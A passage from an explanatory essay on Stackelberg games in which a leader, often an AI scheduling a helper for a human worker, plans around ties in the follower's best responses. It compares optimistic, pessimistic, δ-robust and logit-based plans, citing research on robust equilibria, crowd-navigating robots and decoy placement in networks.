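Gan and colleagues, a team that shares three members with Guo and colleagues, describe failures of inducibility as "rare and extreme cases", and in their simulations the leader could almost always secure the response it wanted. The two teams' results probably differ because they built their games differently. Gan and colleagues drew every payoff separately from a continuous range, which makes exact ties unlikely. Guo and colleagues used whole-number payoffs between −5 and 5 and patrols that link many targets. Real tasks are often more like Guo and colleagues' games, with fixed shifts, indivisible equipment and rules that apply to several people at once.

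### When the leader wants a mixture

A margin also can't help if the leader wants the follower to divide their time between two actions. In one of Sinha's examples, the follower wants to match the leader's action, so an even split by the leader makes the follower indifferent between all mixtures of the two. The leader doesn't know which of the follower's actions will be useful and, disliking risk, wants the follower to do half of each. But any slight change in the leader's commitment makes the follower choose only one action. In a similar example with a different measure of risk, the leader values the even split at 0.5 and either extreme at 0.25.

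An AI would face this problem if it did not know which station's products customers would order and wanted the worker to spend half the day at each. An indifferent worker might agree, but if the AI gave more help at A, the worker would spend the whole day there instead.

Sinha proves that ties disappear if the follower strictly prefers blending two options whose risks differ, and if no two blends of their best options have exactly the same consequences in every circumstance. The follower then has a single best mixture, which shifts gradually as the leader's commitment changes. But because the best response may be a mixture, the leader can no longer find the best commitment by checking one follower action at a time. Sinha proves that even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

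### Paying for the response

If the AI can't create a margin by changing its schedule, it may be able to pay for one. Suppose the worker receives a bonus $b$ for going to A, measured in the same units as the value of help. The worker is now indifferent when $3x+b=2(1-x)$, or

$$x=\frac{2-b}{5}$$

With the cap at 0.4, a bonus of 0.1 makes the worker prefer A by 0.1. The AI then gets 7.6 minus the cost of the bonus, instead of a guaranteed 0.8. Even if each unit of bonus reduces output by ten units, the AI gets 6.6. Savage suggested the same small bonus for detecting indifference, but here it removes the indifference. Leaving food in the open would likewise remove the lion's indifference.

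Without a cap, a bonus is better than a change of schedule if a unit of bonus costs the AI less than 1.2, because changing the schedule lowers output by 1.2 for each unit of margin. If a unit of bonus costs exactly 1, the AI should go further and replace all of the help at A with a bonus of 2.1. The helper then stays at B all day and output is 10, so the AI keeps 7.9 after paying the bonus, compared with 7.48 for the schedule with the same margin.

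The designer still has to put the margin into the program. An AI that optimises the bonus under the optimistic assumption will pay exactly 2, which leaves the worker indifferent again.

The incentive can be money, better tools at A, or an earlier finish, as long as the worker knows about it before choosing and gets it only by going to A. An incentive can depend on anything the AI can observe, so the AI can also secure the mixture, which no schedule could, by rewarding the worker only for spending half the day at each station.

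## Planning for the worst of the equally good responses

A margin keeps the AI from depending on how an indifferent worker chooses, but the designer has to remember to add it. A pessimistic AI's objective already includes this caution, because it judges each schedule by the worst output that any of the worker's best responses could produce. In the two-station example, the exact version of this problem has no solution. The problem becomes solvable, and more realistic, when the AI also guards against responses that are slightly worse for the worker.

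### Why there may be no best schedule

Let $g(x)$ be the output that the AI can count on if the worker breaks ties in the worst way:

$$g(x)=\min_{y\in BR(x)}L(x,y)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x\le 0.4\\ 10-6x & \text{if } x>0.4\end{cases}$$

The guarantee keeps rising as $x$ approaches 0.4 from above, but drops to 0.8 at 0.4 itself. No schedule reaches 7.6, the supremum of $g$ (the smallest number that $g$ never exceeds), so the weak Stackelberg equilibrium does not exist here.

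Pujara and Sinha give conditions under which a pessimistic solution must exist. They require smooth payoffs, a closed and bounded set of choices, and best responses that do not vanish suddenly. The last condition means that if $y$ is a best response to $x$, every commitment very close to $x$ must have a best response very close to $y$. Station B violates this condition because it is a best response at 0.4 but not at 0.401, where the only best response is A. When the follower picks from a short list of distinct actions, the condition fails at almost every tie, since a slight change of commitment usually makes one of the tied actions strictly better. A solution can still exist when the condition fails. For example, if a manager caps $x$ at 0.4, there is a solution at exactly 0.4.

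When no solution exists, the leader can look for a commitment whose guarantee is within a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the supremum, as Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) propose in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*. With $\alpha=0.006$, the AI could choose $x=0.401$. But $\alpha$ measures only how much output the AI is willing to lose, and a real worker may not notice such a small margin.

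### A third level of optimisation

The optimistic problem has two levels, the worker's choice and the AI's, and software can optimise both together. If the worker's problem is well behaved, the software can do this by replacing that problem with a set of equations and inequalities.

The pessimistic problem puts another optimisation between these two. For each schedule, the AI has to find all the responses that maximise $F$, then find the one with the lowest $L$, before it can compare schedules. Pujara and Sinha call this a "three level task" and note that the usual reduction to a single level no longer works directly.

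The extra level adds little computation when there is one follower with a short list of actions. Coniglio and colleagues describe von Stengel and Zamir's method, which solves two linear programs per action. The first checks that the action is a best response across a whole region of commitments, not just along a boundary, and the second finds the best commitment in that region. The method finds the supremum, 7.6 for the two stations, but not a schedule that achieves it. Tasks with many steps are harder, and *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives its pessimistic results only for games in which the leader alone controls how the situation changes from step to step.

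### The δ-robust equilibrium

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan and colleagues let the follower take any action in $BR_\delta(x)$, the list of actions that fall short of the best by less than $\delta$. The leader prepares for the worst action on that list:

$$R(\delta)=\max_x\ \min_{y\in BR_\delta(x)}L(x,y)$$

A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a commitment that solves this problem and the worst response to it. The leader does not need to know why the follower chooses a suboptimal response.

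Gan and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists in every game for every $\delta$ above zero. The proof depends on the list excluding any action that falls short by exactly $\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $x=0.42$, the worker gets 1.26 at A and 1.16 at B. B falls short by exactly 0.1, so it is off the list and the AI can count on 7.48. If the list included B, the AI would need an $x$ slightly above 0.42 to remove it. There would again be no solution, because a smaller excess would always be better.

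The same reasoning works for any sequence of commitments that approaches some $x$ while the guarantees approach the supremum. Any action on the list at $x$ falls short by strictly less than $\delta$, so it is also on the list at commitments close enough to $x$. Moving to $x$ can therefore remove actions from the list but not add any, so the guarantee cannot suddenly drop. If the list includes only exact ties, an action can join it at $x$ without being on it at nearby commitments, as B does at 0.4.

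Pita and colleagues had used a similar follower in their algorithm COBRA but handled the boundary differently. Gan and colleagues point out that the COBRA follower breaks ties against the leader when an action falls short by less than $\delta$, and in the leader's favour when it falls short by exactly $\delta$.

### What robustness costs

At the two stations, keeping B off the list takes a margin of $\delta$, which the AI creates by setting $x=0.4+0.2\delta$. Its guarantee is then

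$$R(\delta)=7.6-1.2\,\delta\qquad\text{for } 0<\delta\le 3$$

At $\delta=3$, the helper spends the whole day at A and output is 4. For any larger $\delta$, no schedule keeps B off the list. Output is always lower with the worker at B, where it is $2x$, so the AI's best schedule is still $x=1$, but the guaranteed output drops from 4 to 2.

The lower figure is the maximin value, the best guarantee against any action at all:

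$$\max_x\ \min_y\ L(x,y)=2$$

The table compares four schedules by the worst output each can bring, depending on how much the worker might give up.

| Share of time at A | Output if the worker goes to A | Worst case, shortfall below 0.1 | Worst case, shortfall below 1 | Worst case, any response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (optimistic) | 7.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.42 (robust, $\delta=0.1$) | 7.48 | 7.48 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
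| 0.60 (robust, $\delta=1$) | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 1.20 |
| 1.00 (maximin) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Guarding against exact ties reduces output by almost nothing here, and guarding against near-ties of 0.1 reduces it by 0.12. Guarding against every possible response reduces it by 3.6, nearly half, even when the worker responds sensibly. This broader caution better prepares the AI for a worker who gives up a full day's help, worth 3 to them, to stand at B for no benefit.

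Between these extremes, the right $\delta$ depends on how often people make sacrifices of a given size. Moving from $x=0.42$ to $x=0.60$ lowers output by 1.08 if the worker goes to A either way. It raises output by 5.56 if the worker would go to B at 0.42 but to A at 0.60. The move raises average output if more than about 16 per cent of workers would switch like this.

### A bound for any game

Gan and colleagues prove that $R(\delta)$ never rises as $\delta$ grows and lies between the optimistic value and the maximin value. How fast it falls depends on the inducibility gap, $\Delta$, which is the largest number such that, for every follower action, the leader has some commitment that makes that action better for the follower than all the others by at least $\Delta$. At the two stations, the AI can make A better by up to 3 and B better by up to 2, so $\Delta$ is 2.

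Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, let $L^*$ be the optimistic value, and let $\delta$ be smaller than $\Delta$. Then

$$R(\delta)\ \ge\ L^*-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

The proof reuses the mixing argument for margins. Here $z$ is a commitment that makes the wanted response better than every other action by at least $\Delta$, and the leader mixes it with the optimistic commitment $x^*$:

$$\hat x=\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\Big)x^*+\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\,z$$

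The follower then prefers the wanted response to any other by at least $(\delta/\Delta)\cdot\Delta=\delta$, so it is the only response on the list. The leader's payoff under $z$ is at least 0, so the mixture gives the leader at least $(1-\delta/\Delta)L^*$. Since $L^*$ is at most 1, the loss is at most $\delta/\Delta$.

The bound is rather loose at the two stations. Applying it requires dividing the worker's payoffs by 3 and output by 10. If $\delta$ is 0.1 before this rescaling, the bound allows a loss of 0.05 on the new scale, or 0.5 units of output, while the true loss is 0.12. The bound allows for zero output under $z$, and it uses the margin of 2 available for B although the AI only cares about A.

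A result like this requires a positive $\Delta$. Gan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the leader has one action and the follower has two. Both of the follower's actions are worth 1 to the follower, but one is worth 0 to the leader and the other is worth 1. The optimistic value is 1, yet $R(\delta)$ is 0 however small $\delta$ is, because the leader cannot influence the follower's choice.

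### When both extremes do badly

Gan and colleagues construct a game to show that the optimistic and maximin policies can both do much worse than the robust one, so the robust policy is worth computing. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, ½ | ¼, ½ | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ |

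An optimistic leader plays row 1, hoping for 1, and gets ¼ if the follower picks $y_2$. A maximin leader plays row 3 to guard against $y_3$, and also gets ¼. For any $\delta$ up to ½, the robust leader plays row 2 and gets ½. The follower would lose ½ by choosing $y_3$ in row 2, so the robust leader ignores that response.

This game is unusual because $y_1$ and $y_2$ are tied under every commitment, so no margin can separate them. The two-station example shows the same problem without such a tie. Against a worker who may overlook differences below 0.1, the optimistic schedule guarantees 0.8 and the maximin schedule 4, while the robust schedule guarantees 7.48. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first two fall short of the robust schedule by about 0.67 and 0.35, both more than a quarter.

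Robust planning also differs from adding a margin to an optimistic plan, because a margin rules out every response except the intended one, while a robust leader rules out only responses that would do enough harm. Another game by Gan and colleagues, with numbers added here, illustrates this. Under the leader's favourite action, the follower is indifferent between two responses that give the leader payoffs of 1 and 0.95. To make the follower prefer the response worth 1 by a margin of 0.2, the leader has to spend a fifth of its time on an action that brings it nothing, which reduces its payoff to 0.8. A robust leader with $\delta=0.2$ keeps the tie and plans for the worse response, which gives it 0.95.

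### Computing a robust plan

The robust problem is difficult because the leader's commitment determines the whole list of near-best responses, and $n$ follower actions can form $2^n-1$ different lists. Gan and colleagues prove that even getting within $1/(2n)$ of the best payoff is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. They turn this problem into a game where each leader action stands for a set, and the payoffs force the leader to play each action with either almost zero or substantial probability. Finding the best commitment then amounts to deciding which sets to use.

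They also give an approximation scheme, an algorithm that gets within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff. It first lays a grid over the leader's commitments, using only probabilities that are multiples of $1/k$, with

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\log 2n}{2\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

Every commitment has a nearby grid point that gives the leader nearly the same payoff for each follower action. But neighbouring commitments can lead to different lists of possible follower responses, so checking only the grid points is not enough. For each grid point, the algorithm sets a target payoff for the leader and marks the responses that would fall short of it. It then uses linear programs to search for a nearby commitment under which an unmarked response is best for the follower and beats every marked response by at least $\delta$.

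If the leader has $m$ actions, the running time grows roughly like $m^k$. This makes the algorithm quasi-polynomial in the size of the game, meaning slower than a polynomial-time algorithm but faster than an exponential-time one. It is mainly of theoretical interest, because with ten leader actions, five follower actions and an error of 0.1, the grid has about 15 trillion points, while the paper's exact method needs only 240 linear programs. With 20 follower actions, the exact method would need about 110 million. A designer whose AI faces a handful of human options can solve the problem exactly. One whose AI faces many can use the mixture from the proof, which is quick to compute and within $\delta/\Delta$ of the best when $\delta$ is below $\Delta$.

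The AI may also have to estimate the payoffs. If each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, two actions can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$ more than they seem to, so Gan and colleagues have the leader plan for $\delta+2\varepsilon$. At the two stations, an error of up to 0.05 would raise $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower output from 7.48 to 7.36. By their formula, the AI would need about 1,000 trials of each of the four combinations of helper and worker to be 95 per cent sure that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1.

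### Several people responding at once

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, accept that a leader with one indifferent follower could reasonably expect that follower to choose the response the leader prefers. But they study several followers who respond to each other as well as to the leader. Such a group may have several equilibria, meaning combinations of actions in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. Some equilibria can be much better for the followers than others, so an optimistic leader may be counting on people to act against their common interest.

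In one of their examples, two followers each choose 0 or 1 and gain only if their choices match. The leader loses the sum of the followers' gains.

| | Both choose 0 | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's first action** | 2 each | 3 each |
| **Leader's second action** | 1 each | 100 each |

An optimistic leader takes the second action, expecting the followers to settle for 1 each and cost it only 2. The followers have every reason to choose 1 instead, and the leader loses 200. A robust leader takes the first action and never loses more than 6. The example is extreme, and any sensible prediction of the followers would also have avoided the loss of 200. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that a leader who can predict which equilibrium the followers will choose should plan for that one.

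Another of their examples shows why near-equilibria matter. Two followers both gain when both become more active, but neither gains from being active alone. The only exact equilibrium is for both to do nothing, because once one is active, the other can always gain a little by doing more, so it has no best response. If the leader plans for this equilibrium, the leader expects a payoff of 4. But when both followers are very active, each has almost nothing left to gain by doing more, and the leader can guarantee a payoff of at most 1. Li and colleagues therefore let the followers fall slightly short of their best responses, calculate the payoff the leader can guarantee, and take its limit as the shortfall shrinks to zero.

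Computation is also harder with several followers. Coniglio and colleagues show that if two followers each choose a single action without randomising, the optimistic problem remains easy but the pessimistic one is NP-hard. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, found a class of games in which a program can efficiently find responses that are close to the worst. They used this to train a tax policy for a simulated economy and report that it improved welfare by up to 15 per cent, even with taxpayers that were not part of its training. Those taxpayers were also programs, so the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would work with people.

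### Robots that stop in crowds

The main practical objection to pessimism is that it makes machines too cautious to be useful. In an extreme case, which researchers who build robots for crowded places call the freezing robot problem, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that performance suffers well before a robot stops. It cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

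A maximin AI at the two stations could make a similar mistake. Suppose it could also do a separate job that produces 2.5 whatever the worker does. The AI would choose that job, because 2.5 is more than 2, and would give up the 7.48 it could get from any worker who notices a difference of 0.1.

According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), overly cautious predictions can together block every path, but a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of each person's movement if it has no model of cooperation. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) traces freezing to planners that predict people's movements first and then plan around them, as if people would not react to the robot, when in practice they step aside. *Frozone* (2020) describes a navigation method that made freezing less common, but concludes that no robot using it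 could avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

This is a strong argument against planning for every possible movement, but a weaker one against planning for the worst near-best response. Walking into a robot is much worse for a pedestrian than avoiding it, so that movement would not be on the list of near-best responses for any reasonable $\delta$. The list also changes with the robot's commitment, so the planner can account for people making way for a robot whose path they can see. This reply depends on the robot having a fairly accurate estimate of what people want. If the estimate is wrong, the list may leave out the movement that causes a collision.

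### Planning for the worst human movement

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, limit pessimism in a different way. Their robot treats the person as an opponent who wants to maximise the robot's cost function, but it considers only movements whose squared distance from a predicted path is within a limit $\lambda$ set by the designer. The robot relies on its prediction when $\lambda$ is near zero and prepares for almost any movement when $\lambda$ is very large. Unlike $\delta$, $\lambda$ limits how unexpected a movement can be, not how much worse it can be for the person. It can therefore still exclude a harmful movement that is just as good for the person as the predicted one.

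In simulations with up to ten people, a larger $\lambda$ led to fewer collisions but longer routes. When the robot predicted that people would follow it around, it kept further away from them and was worse at reaching its goal.

Christie and Losey then tested the method with 24 people. Each person built a Lego tower while a small drone circled the workspace, and had to keep crossing the drone's path to fetch blocks. Everyone spent five minutes with the new method and five with an older one. With the new method, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often. It also completed slightly more circuits, though this difference could easily be chance ($p=0.14$). People rated the drone as safer and more attentive when it used the new method. The paper reports its test results as F statistics, but the p-values fit only if they are t statistics. If they were F statistics, the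 differences in ratings would not be significant.

The study suggests that a robot can plan for bad cases without getting less done. It does not show that pessimism caused the improvement, because the older method also treats the encounter as a game between robot and person. The new method may have done better because it finds better solutions to a similar problem.

### Partners are not adversaries

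The AI can plan for the worst response at a tie without assuming that the worker wants to reduce output. Most workers do not, but a worker who is indifferent can still choose B out of habit. Because the precaution gives up only 0.12 out of 7.6, the AI can have good reason to take it even if it thinks ill will is unlikely.

The objection is much stronger when the AI can't get rid of the bad response. Suppose the worker can also take the day off, which produces nothing and is worth 0.05 less to them than working at A, whatever the schedule. With $\delta$ at 0.05 or less, the robust AI ignores this option and can guarantee at least 7.54. With $\delta=0.1$, it has to plan for a day off whenever A is the best response, so it stops trying to bring the worker to A. Its best guarantee is then 0.78, at $x=0.39$, where the worker slightly prefers B.

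This is a bad trade. At $x=0.42$, output would be 7.48 if the worker went to A and zero if they took the day off. Choosing 0.39 instead makes sense only if the worker would take the day off about nine times in ten. The robust formula leaves out how likely each response is, because it treats the worst one on the list as certain. To weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss, the AI needs an estimate of how often people choose each response.

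## Planning with a probability for each response

If the AI knows how likely the worker is to choose each response, it can compare schedules by their expected output. The calculation is simple, but someone has to supply the probabilities. The best schedule depends heavily on whether they apply only to exact ties or also allow for a worker who sometimes picks the slightly worse station.

### Probabilities for exact ties

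A designer who knows nothing about how the follower breaks ties can treat the tied responses as equally likely. Salas calls this the neutral approach and gives an example where it leads to a decision that neither an optimist nor a pessimist would make. The leader chooses a number from 0 to 10, which determines a range of possible costs to the leader. The follower can choose any cost in that range and is indifferent between them.

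| Leader's decision | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

An optimistic leader chooses 8, a pessimistic leader chooses 0, and a neutral leader chooses 10.

Equal shares depend on how the designer counts the options. If station A has two equivalent workbenches, dividing the probability equally among three places gives A two thirds of it, and the expected output at $x=0.4$ is about 5.3. Dividing it equally between the two stations gives an expected output of 4.2. A designer should therefore group equivalent options before assigning shares.

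The version that Mallozzi and Morgan introduced in 1996 allows unequal probabilities. Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, give an example in which a rough guess at the probabilities is enough. The leader chooses $x$ between −1 and 1 to minimize $x+y$, and the follower is indifferent between $y=x^2$ and $y=-x^2$. The optimistic solution, $x=-1$, remains the best choice until the probability of $y=x^2$, the worse response for the leader, exceeds three quarters. Above that, the best $x$ moves gradually towards the pessimistic solution, $-\tfrac12$.

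The weights can also depend on the leader's decision. Salas and Svensson (2020), in *Existence of solutions for deterministic bilevel games under a general Bayesian approach*, define a belief as a rule that gives, for each decision $x$, a probability distribution over the follower's best responses to $x$. They prove that the leader has a best decision if the set of possible decisions is closed and bounded, the leader's cost never jumps upwards at a limit, and the belief is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the decision changes the probabilities only slightly.

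No belief of this kind can be continuous in the two-station example, because A is the only best response just above $x=0.4$ and B is the only one just below it. The probability of A has to jump from 0 to 1. Salas and Svensson prove that equal shares are continuous in a large class of linear problems, but in those problems the leader's decision changes what the follower can do, whereas the helper's schedule changes what each station is worth to the worker. Because of the jump, unless the worker is certain to pick A at the tie, the AI has no best schedule, just like a pessimistic AI.

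### When to stay at the tie

Earlier, the break-even point for the two stations was 98.2 per cent: if a margin of 0.1 is enough to bring the worker to A, the AI should stay at $x=0.4$ only if an indifferent worker is more likely than that to pick A. Every tie has a similar threshold. Suppose that two tied responses differ by $G$ in their value to the leader, that securing the better one costs $c$, and that an indifferent follower picks the better one with probability $q$. Staying at the tie then loses $(1-q)G$ on average, so it is worthwhile only if

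$$(1-q)\,G<c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>1-\frac{c}{G}$$

For the move to $x=0.42$, $c$ is 0.12 and $G$ is 6.8. If the gap were only 0.2, the threshold would be 40 per cent, so a probability of 50 per cent would be enough.

The threshold also falls when the margin costs more. With the manager's cap at $x=0.4$, the AI could pay a bonus of 0.1. In the costliest case considered earlier, this left it with 6.6. It should then pay unless $q$ is above about 85 per cent.

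A designer could take $q$ from published results on position effects, or estimate it from the worker's own record. But collecting a record long enough to justify staying at the tie would take months. Even if the worker always picked A, the AI would need 169 picks to be 95 per cent confident that $q$ was above 98.2 per cent. Measuring $q$ is hardly worth the effort when the AI can move away from the tie by a margin with little loss.

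### Probabilities from unknown payoffs

Muñoz, Salas and Svensson (2022), in *Exploiting the polyhedral geometry of stochastic linear bilevel programming*, derive the probabilities from the leader's uncertainty about what the follower wants. If the follower's payoffs come from a continuous distribution, an exact tie has probability zero in the problems they study. Each response's probability is then the probability of drawing payoffs that make it best.

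Suppose help at A is worth $v$ to the worker, where $v$ is equally likely to be anything between 2.5 and 3.5. The worker goes to A if $vx$ is greater than $2(1-x)$, which has a probability of 50 per cent at $x=0.40$, 74 per cent at 0.42 and 100 per cent from about 0.444 upwards. The best schedule is $x\approx 0.444$, with an output of 7.33, so the AI includes a margin without anyone adding one.

For linear problems, Muñoz and colleagues show that the leader's possible decisions divide into regions where the leader's expected cost is linear, so a best decision lies at a corner of one of these regions. Listing every corner takes too long in large problems, so their second method draws random decisions and solves a linear program in the region around each.

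These probabilities describe what the AI doesn't know. The worker's $v$ stays the same from day to day, so the AI can learn it and then reduce the margin. It can't do this with a worker who knows their own preferences but often fails to notice which station is slightly better.

### When people choose imprecisely

Quantal response is the standard model of such a person. Its usual form is the logit formula, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995:

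$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda F(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda F(x,y')}}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the follower's precision, and is unrelated to the distance limit in Christie and Losey's robot. At $\lambda=0$ the follower chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows their choices approach best responses. The odds between two actions are $e^{\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the difference in the actions' payoffs. The same formula therefore makes tied actions equally likely at any precision and nearly tied actions almost equally likely. Because the probabilities change smoothly with $x$, a best commitment always exists.

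The precision $\lambda$ depends on the units of the payoffs. A designer who switches the payoffs from euros to cents must divide $\lambda$ by 100 to keep the same response probabilities. Likewise, the designer must match the payoff scales of two tasks before using a value of $\lambda$ from one in the other.

At the two stations, the probability that the worker goes to A is

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(5x-2)}}$$

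A worker with a precision of 5 picks the better station 62 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.1, and 90 per cent when it is 0.44. The experiments with lotteries suggested that near-ties might extend to differences of 0.15 or 0.5 on the worker's scale. If people choose the better option 90 per cent of the time at the edge of a near-tie, these two differences correspond to precisions of about 15 and 4.4. A precision of 5 is therefore near the imprecise end of a plausible range.

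With this worker, a tiny margin barely raises expected output. Moving from $x=0.4$ to 0.401 was supposed to secure an output of 7.594, but it raises expected output only from 4.20 to 4.24. Even $x=0.42$ gives an expected output of only about 4.97.

The expected output is $2x+P(x)(10-8x)$. Raising $x$ makes the worker more likely to go to A, but lowers output by 6 per unit of $x$ when they do. It also adds 2 per unit when they go to B. At the best schedule, the gains and losses balance:

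$$5\lambda P(1-P)(10-8x)=6P-2(1-P)$$

For $\lambda=5$, this gives $x\approx 0.53$. The worker then has a margin of about 0.63 and goes to A 96 per cent of the time, and expected output is about 6.61. The margin has to be large enough for people to act on it reliably, which here means about six times the 0.1 that seemed sufficient before.

The table gives the expected output of five schedules for workers with different precisions.

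| Share of time at A | Precision 2 | Precision 5 | Precision 10 | Precision 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 0.42 | 4.49 | 4.97 | 5.69 | 7.44 |
| 0.48 | 5.21 | 6.39 | 7.01 | 7.12 |
| 0.526 | 5.56 | 6.61 | 6.83 | 6.84 |
| 0.61 | 5.78 | 6.31 | 6.34 | 6.34 |

The AI usually loses more from a margin that is too small than from one that is too large. It loses about 1.6 if it plans for a precision of 50 when the true value is 5, and 0.6 if it plans for 5 when the true value is 50. A designer who is unsure how precise people are should therefore assume a lower value.

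The day off from the previous section is a harder case because it is always worth 0.05 less to the worker than A, whatever the schedule. The robust AI with $\delta=0.1$ gave up on A and chose $x=0.39$. With a precision of 5, that schedule earns about 2.8 on average, while $x=0.5$ earns about 3.8, even though the worker takes the day off more than 40 per cent of the time.

### Softmax only at near-ties

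*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* uses the logit (softmax) formula in its simulations only when the top two actions differ by less than 0.1. Otherwise the simulated person takes the better action, apart from occasional random exploration. The softmax has a temperature of 1.3, which corresponds to a precision of about 0.77. At that precision, a difference of 0.1 hardly affects the choice, and the better of two actions has a probability of at most 52 per cent.

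At the two stations, this rule would make expected output jump at $x=0.42$. Just below that point, the worker would choose almost at random and expected output would be about 4.3. At 0.42 the difference reaches 0.1, so the worker would always go to A and output would be 7.48. The best schedule is therefore the same as the robust one with $\delta=0.1$. The rule is convenient for a simulation, but a designer should not assume that real people become perfectly reliable at a particular threshold. If the true threshold were 0.12, the AI would lose almost half its output with this schedule.

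### Ties in a computer network

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compared optimistic and logit planning in a simulated network of 16 machines. The defender commits to a probability of placing a decoy on each machine, and the attacker sees these probabilities before picking a target. Several machines are copies of each other, as backup servers often are.

In the main version of the game, the optimistic plan left the attacker indifferent between five machines. The defender expected a payoff of −76.92 but got between −77.41 and −77.45 against logit attackers. In a version with older vulnerability scores, nine machines were tied, and the defender expected −63.1 but got about −80. Rahman and colleagues prove that, as the attacker's precision grows, the shortfall approaches the defender's best payoff among the tied responses minus the defender's average payoff across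 them. For the AI at $x=0.4$, that difference would be $7.6-4.2=3.4$.

The logit plan protected nearly the same machines as the optimistic one in the main game, but with slightly different probabilities. A logit planner can make the tied targets more equal in value to the defender, instead of trying to steer the attacker to one favourable target. It then matters less which one the attacker picks. This is useful when creating a margin would lower the defender's payoff too much or, as with identical machines, is hard to do.

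They also found that a more precise follower can be better for a defender. In a network of eight machines, the defender did worst against an attacker with a precision of 0.5, and better against both more random and more precise attackers. The two stations have a similar low point. With a completely random worker, the AI can keep the helper at B all day and expect 5. With a precision of about 0.24, it can expect only 4.2 from its best schedule, because the worker reacts to the schedule just enough for neglecting A to hurt the AI, but not enough for extra help at A to be worthwhile.

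### If the model is wrong

One objection to the logit formula is that real people don't follow it. It leaves out position, habit and goodwill, and in the experiments on identical objects, people often did not split ties evenly. A designer who has measured such a bias can add it to the payoff of the favoured option, but the shape of the curve may still be wrong.

Rahman and colleagues tested how errors in the defender's estimate of the attacker's precision affect the plans, varying the true precision and the estimate separately from 0.5 to 50. The logit plan beat the optimistic one in all 144 combinations across four games. In the main game its advantage was 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1 per cent of the defender's loss. The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 per cent from a separate set of games with rescaled payoffs, but these are hard to reconcile with the main results. The consistency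 of the advantage is therefore better evidence for the logit plan than its size.

Then they kept the plan for a precision of 2 and tested it against 18 attackers, many of whom did not follow the logit formula. It beat 12, including attackers with a different kind of random error and one who chose whichever of its near-best targets was worst for the defender. It effectively tied with two and lost narrowly to four. The losses were to attackers who usually took the exact best response but sometimes chose at random, and to one who played the best response to a defender who spreads decoys evenly.

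The same weakness appears at the two stations if the worker notices every difference but picks at random one day in ten. The AI would then earn about 7.25 at $x=0.401$ and only 6.55 at the logit schedule of 0.526, because a larger margin does not prevent random picks. To tell this worker from a logit worker, the AI has to see how often the worker makes mistakes at several margins, because only the logit worker makes fewer mistakes as the margin grows.

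Because these attackers were all simulated, the results show that a logit plan can tolerate some errors in the model, but not that the model describes human choices well. Researchers have tested whether it does in security games, where a variant called SUQR also accounts for people weighing the features of each option differently.

### Averages and individuals

One set of probabilities for everyone can hide clear individual preferences. Suppose half the workers value help at A at 2.5 and half at 3.5, and all of them choose perfectly. At $x=0.42$, the first half go to B and the second half to A. Raising $x$ to 0.45 is enough to bring everyone to A, with an output of 7.30, but a designer who looks only at the average may conclude that workers can hardly tell the stations apart and set a very large margin.

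The designer can avoid this by giving each type of worker its own probabilities and averaging the AI's payoff over the types. An AI that works with the same person repeatedly can also learn that person's payoffs. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study a leader that learns the payoffs of a logit follower. After each round, the leader finds the payoffs that make the follower's past choices most likely. It then picks its next action partly for its own payoff and partly for what the response will reveal about the follower's payoffs.

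The AI usually learns most from schedules near the tie, where the worker's choice is hardest to predict. With a precision of 5, a day at $x=0.42$ gives the AI almost four times as much information about the value of help at A as a day at 0.526, by Chen and colleagues' measure. It also lowers expected output by about 1.6. The AI should therefore do most of its experimenting early, when it has the most time to benefit from what it learns. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, which had no human participants, a leader who explored in this way reached the best commitment sooner.

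### Rare disasters

A plan with a high average payoff can still carry a small chance of disaster. Expected value already weights disasters by their probability, so the first remedy is to make sure the AI's payoffs include the full harm of an injury or a ruined batch.

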